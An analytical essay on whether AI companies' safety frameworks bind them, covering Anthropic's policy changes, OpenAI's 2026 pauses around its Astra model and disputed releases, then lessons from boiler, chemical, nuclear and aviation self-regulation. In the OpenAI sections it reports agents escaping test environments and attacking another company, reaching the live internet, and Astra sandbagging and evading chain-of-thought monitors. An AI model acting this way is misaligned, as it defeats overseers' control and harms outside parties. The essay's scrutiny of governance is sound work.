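If a company's safety framework only formalizes what the company already wants to do, we should expect the company to abandon it as soon as it becomes a burden. Between May 2025 and the autumn of 2026, several frameworks became burdensome enough to test this. Anthropic and OpenAI each accepted some weeks of disruption, or the loss of a share of their computing power, because their rules called for it. When Anthropic expected a rule to set it back by years, it changed the rule before having to follow it.

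Outsiders can judge only what companies publish, which biases the evidence in both directions. They can't credit a company for shelving a dangerous model without telling anyone, or blame one for talking itself into placing a model just below a threshold, since that release would look ordinary.

### Anthropic switches on its stronger protections

In May 2025 Anthropic activated "ASL-3", the third of its AI Safety Levels, which adds protections against misuse and theft. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, and its staff had to make the case that each new model was far enough below the next threshold. They could no longer do this for biological weapons, and that doubt was enough to trigger the protections.

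This is probably the best evidence that a framework can constrain its author. It led to the work on jailbreaks that Karnofsky counts as a partial success for the policy. That work used Anthropic's engineering time and computing power, and it annoyed customers. But Anthropic did not have to pause development. As late as February 2026, it wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses for safety while others continue, had "not yet arisen".

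Anthropic had also made the standard easier to meet shortly beforehand. ASL-3's security requirements had explicitly excluded only one threat, "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning expert employees under the control of a foreign government. On 14 May 2025, according to the policy's change log, the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. It reasoned that large-scale biological misuse was more likely to come from a jailbreak that works on any request than from theft, and that few employees could steal a model. Its threshold for automated research mostly concerned sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't depend on theft.

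The reasoning is respectable, although a company can patch a jailbreak but can't recall a stolen model once a thief has posted it online. The timing is harder to defend, because Anthropic could have reached the same conclusion at any point in the previous months but did so just before it had to say that it met the standard. The change may have settled a real ambiguity, since Anthropic's staff disagreed about whether the standard covered skilled employees. An outside rule-maker might have settled it the same way, but would have had no particular reason to do so that month.

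### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's framework faced a harder test in August 2026, because following it meant delay. OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before it releases a model rated "High", and also during development if the model is rated "Critical". For cyberattacks, a model is Critical if, roughly, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal.

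On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. It released Astra two days later.

The framework was not the only reason for the delay. In July, before the delay, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's 18 August explanation of the slowdown, cites both the attack and Astra's test results. Another incident followed in September.

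| When | What OpenAI stopped | Reason it gave | Part played by the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, for two weeks | Some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models | The Hugging Face incident | Little |
| From 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls | Astra might be Critical | Large |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned training run | The incident and the Astra results | Some |
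| 20 September to 1 October | One training run, then all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | An agent had reached the live internet | Little, directly |

For models below Critical, the framework's main requirement to add safeguards had to be met before release, but the July attack happened earlier, during internal testing. OpenAI could apparently have followed this part of its framework fully and still have let a model attack another company. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI later found that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack.

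The pause on Astra is a better case for frameworks. On 7 August OpenAI knew only that the model might be Critical, and it acted on that possibility, much as Anthropic had in 2025. OpenAI says the stricter security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. OpenAI would not have needed to hold up its largest training run just to advertise that its model was dangerously capable.

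Still, OpenAI had already spent weeks isolating its research systems because of the Hugging Face attack. Much of what the framework required was therefore under way, which made the framework easier to follow. Outsiders can't tell whether the company would have held Astra back if the test results had arrived when no such work was under way.

OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model is also weaker than it seems, because it lasts only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI can specify them in a day and then continue any work that complies, which is close to what it did on 7 August.

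By the time of the release, OpenAI could point to substantial safety gains from the delay. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the July incident, which gave a model chances to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and warned other customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

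OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told Astra to underperform, it could do so undetected, and it sometimes evaded internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these were artificial tests and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Even so, monitoring was one of the safeguards on which OpenAI based the release.

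OpenAI decided that the safeguards as a whole "sufficiently" minimised the risk. It may have been right, and it deserves credit for publishing evidence that critics can use against it. But the framework sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently", and the people who made that judgment worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

It is also unclear how those people were organised. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said its leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks all report to its head of safety. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate subjects, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as a team. The framework gives the formal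 advisory role to a group of company leaders, and neither account describes an obvious breach of it. An outsider can't tell whether the people judging Astra gained or lost influence just before they judged it.

OpenAI began the September pause because an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI first stopped that run, then extended the pause to its other most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives 1 October as the end of the pause.

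The written safety case seems to have helped, because staff could point to a specific assumption that had turned out to be false. The framework's rule on Critical models might also have required a pause, since a safeguard used during development had failed, but OpenAI did not give that as its reason. OpenAI was also under public pressure. It announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites over the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI set that condition and decided when it had been met.

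### Three disputed releases

OpenAI itself announced its decisions about Astra. In three earlier cases, a company released a model and outsiders accused it of disregarding its own framework. Gallagher describes all three in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. She draws on the work of The Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks companies' safety policies, so the charges come from one side, but she includes the companies' replies.

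| Release | Rule, as Gallagher reports it | What happened | Company's explanation | Critics' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, 2025 | No deployment if a model lies more than 50% of the time on the MASK test | It scored 71.9%, a week after xAI published the rule | The model was for coding, so the limit did not apply | Losing control is arguably a greater danger with models that act as agents |
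| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High cyber capability requires safeguards against misalignment | OpenAI rated it High but conceded that its measures might not appear to meet the standard | The wording was ambiguous, and the safeguards applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy | The wording was clear |
| Google's updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | New evaluations after "a material increase in performance" | It scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro | It ran on Gemini 3 Pro, whose evaluations still applied; Google later said it had run extra ones | Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, so Deep Think was probably already using a new model |

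The charge against xAI is the clearest because its rule set a numerical threshold on MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict what it appears to believe when pressured to lie. If the rule made no exception for coding models, xAI broke it within a week. The company may have been right that the test suits some products better than others, but it could have written that into the rule. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but she presumably means the rate of lying, since she also places it just below the threshold.

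xAI's framework scored below the median in SaferAI's review, yet it is the only one of these three that an outsider could check against a single published figure. Had xAI promised "appropriate" honesty instead, there would have been nothing to catch.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is about what a clause in OpenAI's framework means. OpenAI confirms that it first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the framework was not ambiguous. On OpenAI's reading, the safeguards depend on a model's long-range autonomy, which the company says it has no robust way to evaluate, so a model could be very autonomous without triggering the safeguards.

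In August OpenAI treated an uncertain result as a reason for more protection, though in February it had treated one as a reason for less. The February decision may have come from an honest disagreement about the safety rule's wording, but OpenAI could have followed the stricter reading until it rewrote the rule. No outside body could make it follow that reading before the release.

The case against Google is the weakest. Two releases a week apart suggest a shared model but don't prove it, and a model can score much better just by spending longer on each problem. But the rule, as Gallagher quotes it, concerned performance regardless of the underlying model, and a score that more than doubles looks like a material increase. A more convincing defense would have been that skill at abstract puzzles is weak evidence of an ability to help with weapons. Google DeepMind's April 2026 version of the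 framework makes that argument easier, because it requires a new assessment only if the company also believes the gain could undermine its earlier case for release.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had made a promise to stop developing AI, which none of these three disputes involved. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026, when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. As Gallagher notes, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

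The old promise always had an escape clause, which became broader over time. GovAI's analysts trace it to the first version, in which Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, Anthropic said it might lower its protections if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then also make a case to the US government for regulation.

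Version 3.0 removed the language that implied a pause. It also turned several future duties into recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop theft by well-resourced states. The old policy set one threshold at a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and required Anthropic to explain at that point how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy keeps only the later threshold, a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and now only recommends that explanation. It also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of dangers without giving a reason.

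Anthropic kept its existing protections, its responsible scaling officer, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a roughly annual outside check on whether it follows its own procedures.

The new policy adds a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. It also requires a Risk Report every three to six months, in which Anthropic sets out the evidence on its public models and its riskier internal ones and explains why it thinks their benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous, the report needs approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body. An outside reviewer must examine a report if it covers a model that could double the pace of AI progress and Anthropic has removed important information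 from the public version.

Anthropic also made commitments that depend on its competitors. These change what happens when the company doesn't know how careful its competitors are.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | Under version 2 | Under version 3.0, for "highly capable" models |
|---|---|---|
| One has passed a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards | Keeps to its own more modest plans |
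| All those at this level can make strong safety arguments | Full safeguards, or a pause | Matches their level of protection, delaying if necessary |
| None will soon build such a model | Full safeguards, or a pause | Makes a strong safety argument, delaying while it has a significant lead |
| It can't tell | Full safeguards, or a pause | Keeps to its own more modest plans |

The last row is probably the most important, because Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. The strict rule used to stay in place when evidence about rivals was lacking, but under the new policy it applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence. GovAI's analysts say that Anthropic used to have a high starting point that it could lower, and now has a low one that it could raise.

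### Karnofsky's reasons

Anthropic's official argument is that the danger depends on what all developers do, so if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Time that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

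According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers at that point. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He thought such a pause would be a mistake because rivals not far behind would see it as an opportunity and, in the political climate of early 2026, it would make Anthropic look deluded and alarmist rather than persuade governments to act.

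He also thought the policy was distorting the company's judgement. He wrote that the severe consequences of crossing a threshold created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

This is a remarkable admission from a framework's chief reviser, because critics had long suspected that a company under commercial pressure would find reasons to place its models below the threshold. Such pressure also leaves no public trace. Suppose a company has ten models whose abilities are hard to classify, and a disinterested expert would put five of them above the threshold, but the company puts only two there. Outsiders see two models released with extra protections and eight ordinary releases, so the framework appears to be working. To find the three models that the company placed too low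 because of commercial pressure, they would need the evidence on all eight.

Karnofsky expects Risk Reports to be more honest because staff can describe a danger without triggering a ruinous penalty. That is plausible, and the reports should also give outsiders more of the evidence they would need. But he reduced the pressure to deny danger partly by reducing what the company must do about it.

Anthropic's later revisions, up to version 3.4, offer a small test of whether softer consequences make a company readier to admit that a model has crossed a line. If they do, one might expect the revisions to keep the line where it was or make it easier to cross. But the July clarification made the research threshold harder to cross in at least one situation. Anthropic may simply have been stating what it had always meant, but the pressure to draw thresholds narrowly may not have come only from the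 promise to pause.

GovAI's analysts started with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and ended with a more positive one. They considered three options for Anthropic: keeping the promise and pausing, keeping the promise and using the escape clause when the time came, or dropping the promise and explaining why. They preferred the last, because a company that relied on the escape clause would be tempted to argue that its contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't.

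That temptation remains under version 3.0 because Anthropic can still justify going ahead by pointing to its rivals. But it must now make that argument in a published report, analyse its competitors, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These conditions are worthwhile, but Anthropic could have added them to the old policy. Karnofsky considered announcing the new rules as a plan for when the company invoked its escape clause, and thought this would not obviously have been wrong. He decided against it partly because staff needed to know whether to work towards achievable goals or towards whatever would make the risk very low.

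GovAI's analysts also worried that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may follow its retreat without publishing similar reports. They noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They thought it could have made more commitments that didn't depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for releases above a certain capability. And if only regulation can solve the collective problem, they argued, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for it.

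Another objection to the argument about competition is that signatories of the European code of practice have made a similar commitment about unacceptable risk, so Anthropic was less alone in its promise than it seemed. But signatories write their own risk tiers, so a rival could make the same commitment while setting a much weaker standard.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Many people who had supported Anthropic's policy felt the company had misled them. One critic recalled more than a dozen conversations in which employees told him that the policy was binding, unlike vaguer assurances about not advancing AI's capabilities, and that he should hold the company to it. Others said people had chosen careers partly because of the promise. They had expected Anthropic to adjust its thresholds and safeguards as it learned, but not to remove the duty to stop.

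Karnofsky answered that in his own writing on if-then commitments he had discussed escape clauses and had always placed his main hopes in regulation. He argued that people should expect a first attempt at a new kind of policy to change dramatically. He accepted that the complaints were probably partly true, but he had seen few specific accounts of who promised what or who had relied on those promises.

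Judged by the policy's text alone, the charge that Anthropic broke its commitment is fairly weak. Anthropic had reserved the right to amend the policy, followed the proper procedure, and published the change before acting on it. A company that meant to deceive people would have done better to keep the promise and quietly decide that no model ever met its condition. The charge that Anthropic misled people is much stronger. GovAI's analysts largely accept Anthropic's reasons, but still say the company gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. Anthropic had benefited from the trust of people who took the promise more seriously than the right to amend it.

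Karnofsky denies that Anthropic will now go ahead whatever the risk. He thinks one company could be right to pause in some circumstances, which he has described in a private document that he may adapt for publication. Until he does, outsiders can't check whether those circumstances have arisen.

The episode shows that the old policy mattered inside Anthropic, since a company has no need to rewrite a rule that its staff ignore. But Anthropic, with its own board's approval, dropped what was probably the most burdensome promise in the industry, and as far as outsiders know, it did so before the promise had delayed development at all.

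### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI began revising its framework after an accident exposed a weakness, and the changes it has described so far are mostly additions. On 18 August it said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing text and covers monitoring, alignment and security throughout training as well as at release. That would address the gap that allowed the July incident.

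By 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had set out early guidelines for the evidence a developer should have before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an aspiration, because AI models change too much between generations to allow the rigour used in aviation or nuclear power, and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, started in November, in which four outside organisations examine the company's work from inside. OpenAI says it also now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. The published Preparedness Framework is still version 2.

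By its own account, OpenAI currently does more than its framework requires. But outsiders have little to hold it to, because OpenAI can relax those extra practices without amending any text or explaining why.

The new version must also address OpenAI's promise to halt and its escape clause. When OpenAI last revised these passages, none of its models had reached the Critical level. Astra has now reached it and is on sale, so a stricter halting rule could stop work on the company's main product. Hubinger argued in 2023 that companies give up possible future profits more readily than present ones, and OpenAI is now rewriting the rule with present profits at stake.

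## What happened when other industries wrote their own safety rules

Hubinger gave no example of voluntary commitments that had shaped regulation, but the American boiler code comes close to being one. Critics of self-regulation can cite the Boeing 737 MAX or the chemical industry's voluntary programme, which economists have studied in unusual detail. Supporters and critics can both cite the history of nuclear power.

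### Steam boilers

One insurer recorded 170 steam boiler explosions in the United States in 1880, roughly one every other day, with 259 people killed and 555 injured, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), puts the number of explosions at 159. A group of machine builders and inventors founded ASME that same year. More than 2,000 boilers exploded in its first decade. About 100,000 were in service by 1890, so roughly one in 500 must have exploded each year, and probably a larger share in the early years, when there were fewer boilers.

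In March 1905 an old reserve boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. Massachusetts set up a five-man board to write boiler rules and published them in 1908, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*. Other states wrote their own rules, so a boiler that was legal in one state could be illegal in the next. ASME formed a committee in 1911 and published a national code in 1915.

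Manufacturers therefore had a commercial reason to want a single code, but some objected to this one's limits on pressure, and a Philadelphia engineer in the trade accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. Western manufacturers feared that eastern firms would use the code to dominate the market, much as Stigler's theory would predict. But Cook's *A Century as a Jurisdiction*, a history by an engineer at California's regulator, reports that the state's largest manufacturer built more boilers in the three years after California adopted the code than in the ten years before, and built them 30% more cheaply.

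Before adopting the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) boiler code, a California state commission appointed committees that included boiler makers, an oil company that used boilers, insurers, city officials and trade unions. It held public hearings in 1916 and then made the code part of its own safety orders. The ASME code is a consensus standard, and more than 800 volunteers now maintain it.

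State or insurance inspectors, not the manufacturer, decide whether a boiler meets the code. In 1919, a group of chief inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to enforce the code uniformly. In 2005, South Carolina became the last state to pass a boiler law, after 30 years of resistance from businesses that used the equipment. The law lets the state shut down a dangerous boiler and fine its owner up to $5,000 per violation.

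In the early 1900s, by Cook's figures, 300 to 400 boilers exploded violently each year, killing 400 to 500 people. Catastrophic failures later became rare, which *Pressure vessel safety*, an article from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, attributes to codes and standards. These probably deserve much of the credit, but insurers, who might have to pay for a factory if they missed a cracked plate, had been inspecting boilers since 1866. In 1915 alone they found about 22,000 dangerous defects, according to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, and they spent about half of their premium income on inspections.

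Other evidence also suggests that safety depended on more than written rules. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1995) found in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* that an 1852 federal law sharply reduced steamboat explosions at first, but that steamboat travel was already getting steadily safer. In the nineteenth century, France set state standards for boilers while Britain left them to industry. Fressoz found in *Political economy of safety standards* that French officials had far fewer resources than the British insurers who controlled the risk in practice.

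Locomotive boilers are a better test of what rules do without insurance, because most of them were uninsured. Fitch noticed that explosions fell within a few years after a federal commission began requiring its approval for the boilers' design, construction and inspection. He had only a year or two of statistics, but the drop is hard to attribute to insurers.

### Responsible Care

Chemical companies wrote their rules mainly to repair their industry's reputation. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish between companies. In 1989 the main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

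Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety program, had a lot in common with today's frontier safety frameworks. Its six codes contained over 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. Chief executives signed a yearly self-assessment that no outsider had to verify. A board member of the industry association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so by 2000, partly because competition law limits how far rivals may punish each other.

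In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, had to report to the federal government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant on the difference:

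relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

Firms that joined were already dirtier than others in their line of business. After joining, they improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they were cautious about saying the programme did harm. They were more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

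The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members cut theirs faster than before, while members continued at about their old rate. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have turned critics' attention to the firms outside it. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more honestly at the start.

A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), found that members' plants polluted more than comparable plants owned by non-members. But the same economists' *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that members' plants had fewer accidents. One plausible explanation is that an accident damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while routine pollution mostly harms other people.

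The association then made outside certification mandatory from 2005, as critics had asked. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined whether certification affected emissions, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined whether it affected accidents.

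| Study | Plants and years | Outcome | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606, 1987–1996 | Improvement in toxic emissions | Members no faster than non-members |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278, 1988–2001 | Toxicity-weighted pollution | 15.9% higher at members' plants |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963, 1988–2001 | Accidents | 0.66 or 2.99 fewer a year per 100 plants, depending on the method |
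| Vidovic and colleagues | 821, 1996–2010 | Emissions after certification | No discernible effect |
| Li and colleagues | 1,136, 1996–2010 | Accidents after certification | No significant effect |

The last two results don't prove that certification did nothing, since accidents are rare and a modest effect could be hard to detect. But they give reason to doubt that an outside check can make up for a weak standard. A certifier can confirm that a company has a system for reducing waste and follows it, even if the company chose an easy target.

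Responsible Care may have done better at protecting reputations. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical firm hurt the others more after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had its own regulatory body. If members were having fewer accidents, some of that renewed trust was deserved, but on pollution it seems to have been misplaced. This is about the closest any of the four industries comes to direct evidence that a company-written standard can bring companies credibility without better conduct.

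### Nuclear power

American nuclear operators set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on more than 100 interviews, Rees describes appalling safety before the accident and surprisingly successful self-regulation after it. The operators were hostages of each other because an accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, so each company had a reason to care how the others ran their reactors.

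According to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), every American company that operated or built commercial reactors was a member of INPO, and 14 utility executives made up its board. INPO and the industry wrote performance objectives together, and these were often stricter than the law. Teams that included staff on loan from other operators visited each plant and gave it a numerical rating. If a company ignored the findings, INPO went to the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, to the company's board. INPO could also suspend the company, which would make insurance hard to get. It had never needed to suspend anyone by 2007, but the operators' mutual insurer could read its reports even without a suspension.

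The public can't read INPO's plant assessments, and INPO expects its members to keep them confidential. A separate public body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), licenses and inspects the plants and can close them. King and Lenox, borrowing Rees's phrase, call the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They write that INPO twice showed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

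In the early 1980s a typical nuclear plant produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced over 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns. Radiation doses and workplace accident rates had both fallen to about a seventh of their former level. These figures come from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) itself, and they don't show how much of the improvement was due to INPO and how much to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Operators also had an unusually strong financial reason to improve, because fewer unexpected shutdowns meant more electricity to sell.

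Self-regulation still missed a serious danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. INPO calls this a "defining moment" for the industry and blames the plant's safety culture, which INPO's inspections are supposed to examine. In 2011 the NRC opened 15 special inspections after safety and security problems. *The NRC and Nuclear Power Plant Safety in 2011* (2012), from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, says many of these events happened because owners had tolerated known problems.

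### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), not Boeing, wrote the safety rules for Boeing's aircraft, but it let Boeing employees decide on its behalf whether much of the company's work met them. The FAA has delegated such work for decades because it has never had enough engineers to do everything itself. It used to appoint and supervise company engineers directly. Under the system that Boeing joined in 2009, Boeing chose the engineers, called "authorized representatives", and they reported to Boeing managers.

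The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* in September 2020 after an 18-month investigation. They found that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test took more than ten seconds to respond when the plane's flight-control software activated by mistake, and that the pilot judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test.

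Boeing also stood to lose money if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft in that case. Staff worried in 2013 that describing the software as new would mean more certification work and more training, so they decided to present it to outsiders as part of an existing system. One of the representatives who were supposed to act for the FAA agreed. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

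The committee faulted FAA managers as well as delegation, finding that they had sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts on other safety questions. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the design might cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet, yet it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the MAX had complied with the rules. The committee took two crashes of a compliant aircraft in five months as evidence that the rules and the regulatory system needed repair.

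Defenders of delegation can reasonably reply that large American airlines had gone nine years, from 2009 to 2018, without a passenger dying in an accident, and that manufacturers' employees had certified much of what they flew. Congress evidently agreed that delegation was worth keeping, because in December 2020 it left the system in place but gave the FAA the power to approve the people manufacturers choose.

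### What made the difference

| | Who wrote the rules | Who checked | What stood behind them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers | Volunteer experts, including makers and users; states adopted the code | State and insurance inspectors | Shutdown, fines, loss of insurance | Explosions became rare, partly for other reasons |
| Chemicals | Trade association, with targets left to each company | The companies; outside certifiers from 2005 | Expulsion, unused as of 2000 | No faster cut in pollution; probably fewer accidents |
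| Nuclear power | INPO and the operators, on top of public rules | Peer inspectors and, separately, the NRC | Peer pressure, loss of insurance, closure by the NRC | Large improvement, with serious lapses |
| 737 MAX | The FAA | Boeing employees, for much of the work | Refusal or grounding by the FAA | Two crashes |

These results seem to have depended less on who wrote the rules than on whether someone outside the company could find out that it was falling short and make it stop. People with a commercial interest helped write the boiler code and INPO's objectives, while a public agency wrote the rules that the 737 MAX satisfied. King and Lenox reached a similar view, proposing that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders". The FAA was an outsider with ample power, but it was not informed about MCAS.

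Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and Responsible Care after 2005 suggests that informed outsiders may not be enough. Its certifiers had access, but the companies still chose their own targets, whereas boiler inspectors check a pressure limit that the owner didn't set. California's law on AI frameworks is closer to Responsible Care in that it lets the developer set the thresholds.

AI companies share a reputation to some extent, and there are few enough of them at the frontier to watch each other. This could help, as the invented company from earlier shows. It would lose $1 billion from a delay and $2 billion from a disaster, so on its own it delays only if the chance of danger is above 50%. Suppose that a disaster would also lose nine rivals $2 billion each, because customers and governments would turn against the whole industry. The ten companies would then have $20 billion at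 stake, and a body acting for all of them would want the delay if the chance of danger were above 5%.

It would need some way to impose the delay, though, and AI companies have no equivalent of INPO. They also compete much harder than nuclear utilities did. King and Lenox report that Rees counted weak competition among the reasons for INPO's success. When a utility shut down a reactor, its neighbours could not quickly take over its customers, but an AI company can quickly take over a rival's. If a disaster at one developer sent its customers to the others, the shared loss in the example would shrink and could even become a gain for them.

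A credible AI regulator is only partly in place. The European Commission can take a model off the market, a power roughly like the NRC's over a reactor, but its power to fine AI developers is only months old. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is not much of a threat. The federal government can clearly frighten a developer, as it did over Anthropic's Fable model. But a threat improves safety only if companies know what they must do to avoid it, and Ball's account suggests they didn't.

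Frontier AI mostly lacks agreed measurements. Boiler inspectors could measure pressure in pounds per square inch, and King and Lenox could compare thousands of chemical plants because federal law required them all to report the same emissions in the same way. They thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Frontier AI is certainly one of them at present, since each company sets its own thresholds and runs its own tests. Agreed measurements are the condition that company experts could do most to supply, as engineers did for boilers.

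The boiler engineers also had some 200 explosions a year to learn from. Each was obvious to anyone nearby, and few killed more than a handful of people. The catastrophes that AI frameworks address would be far larger, and nobody can refine a threshold by waiting for several of them. Smaller failures can be hard for outsiders to see. A model can help someone plan an attack without any visible sign at the company that built it, and when a model misbehaves in testing, the company may be the only one that knows.

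Nuclear power had a similar problem, because meltdowns are too rare and too terrible to measure progress by. INPO instead counted emergency shutdowns, which were frequent, easy to define and embarrassing. AI developers have begun to produce comparable events, such as the escape that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and California and New York now require reports of critical safety incidents. State officials will therefore learn of some of the near misses that only companies used to see. But until developers count the same events in the same way, officials won't be able to tell whether a company that reports few incidents is careful or just isn't reporting them.

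## Whether outside audit would solve the problem

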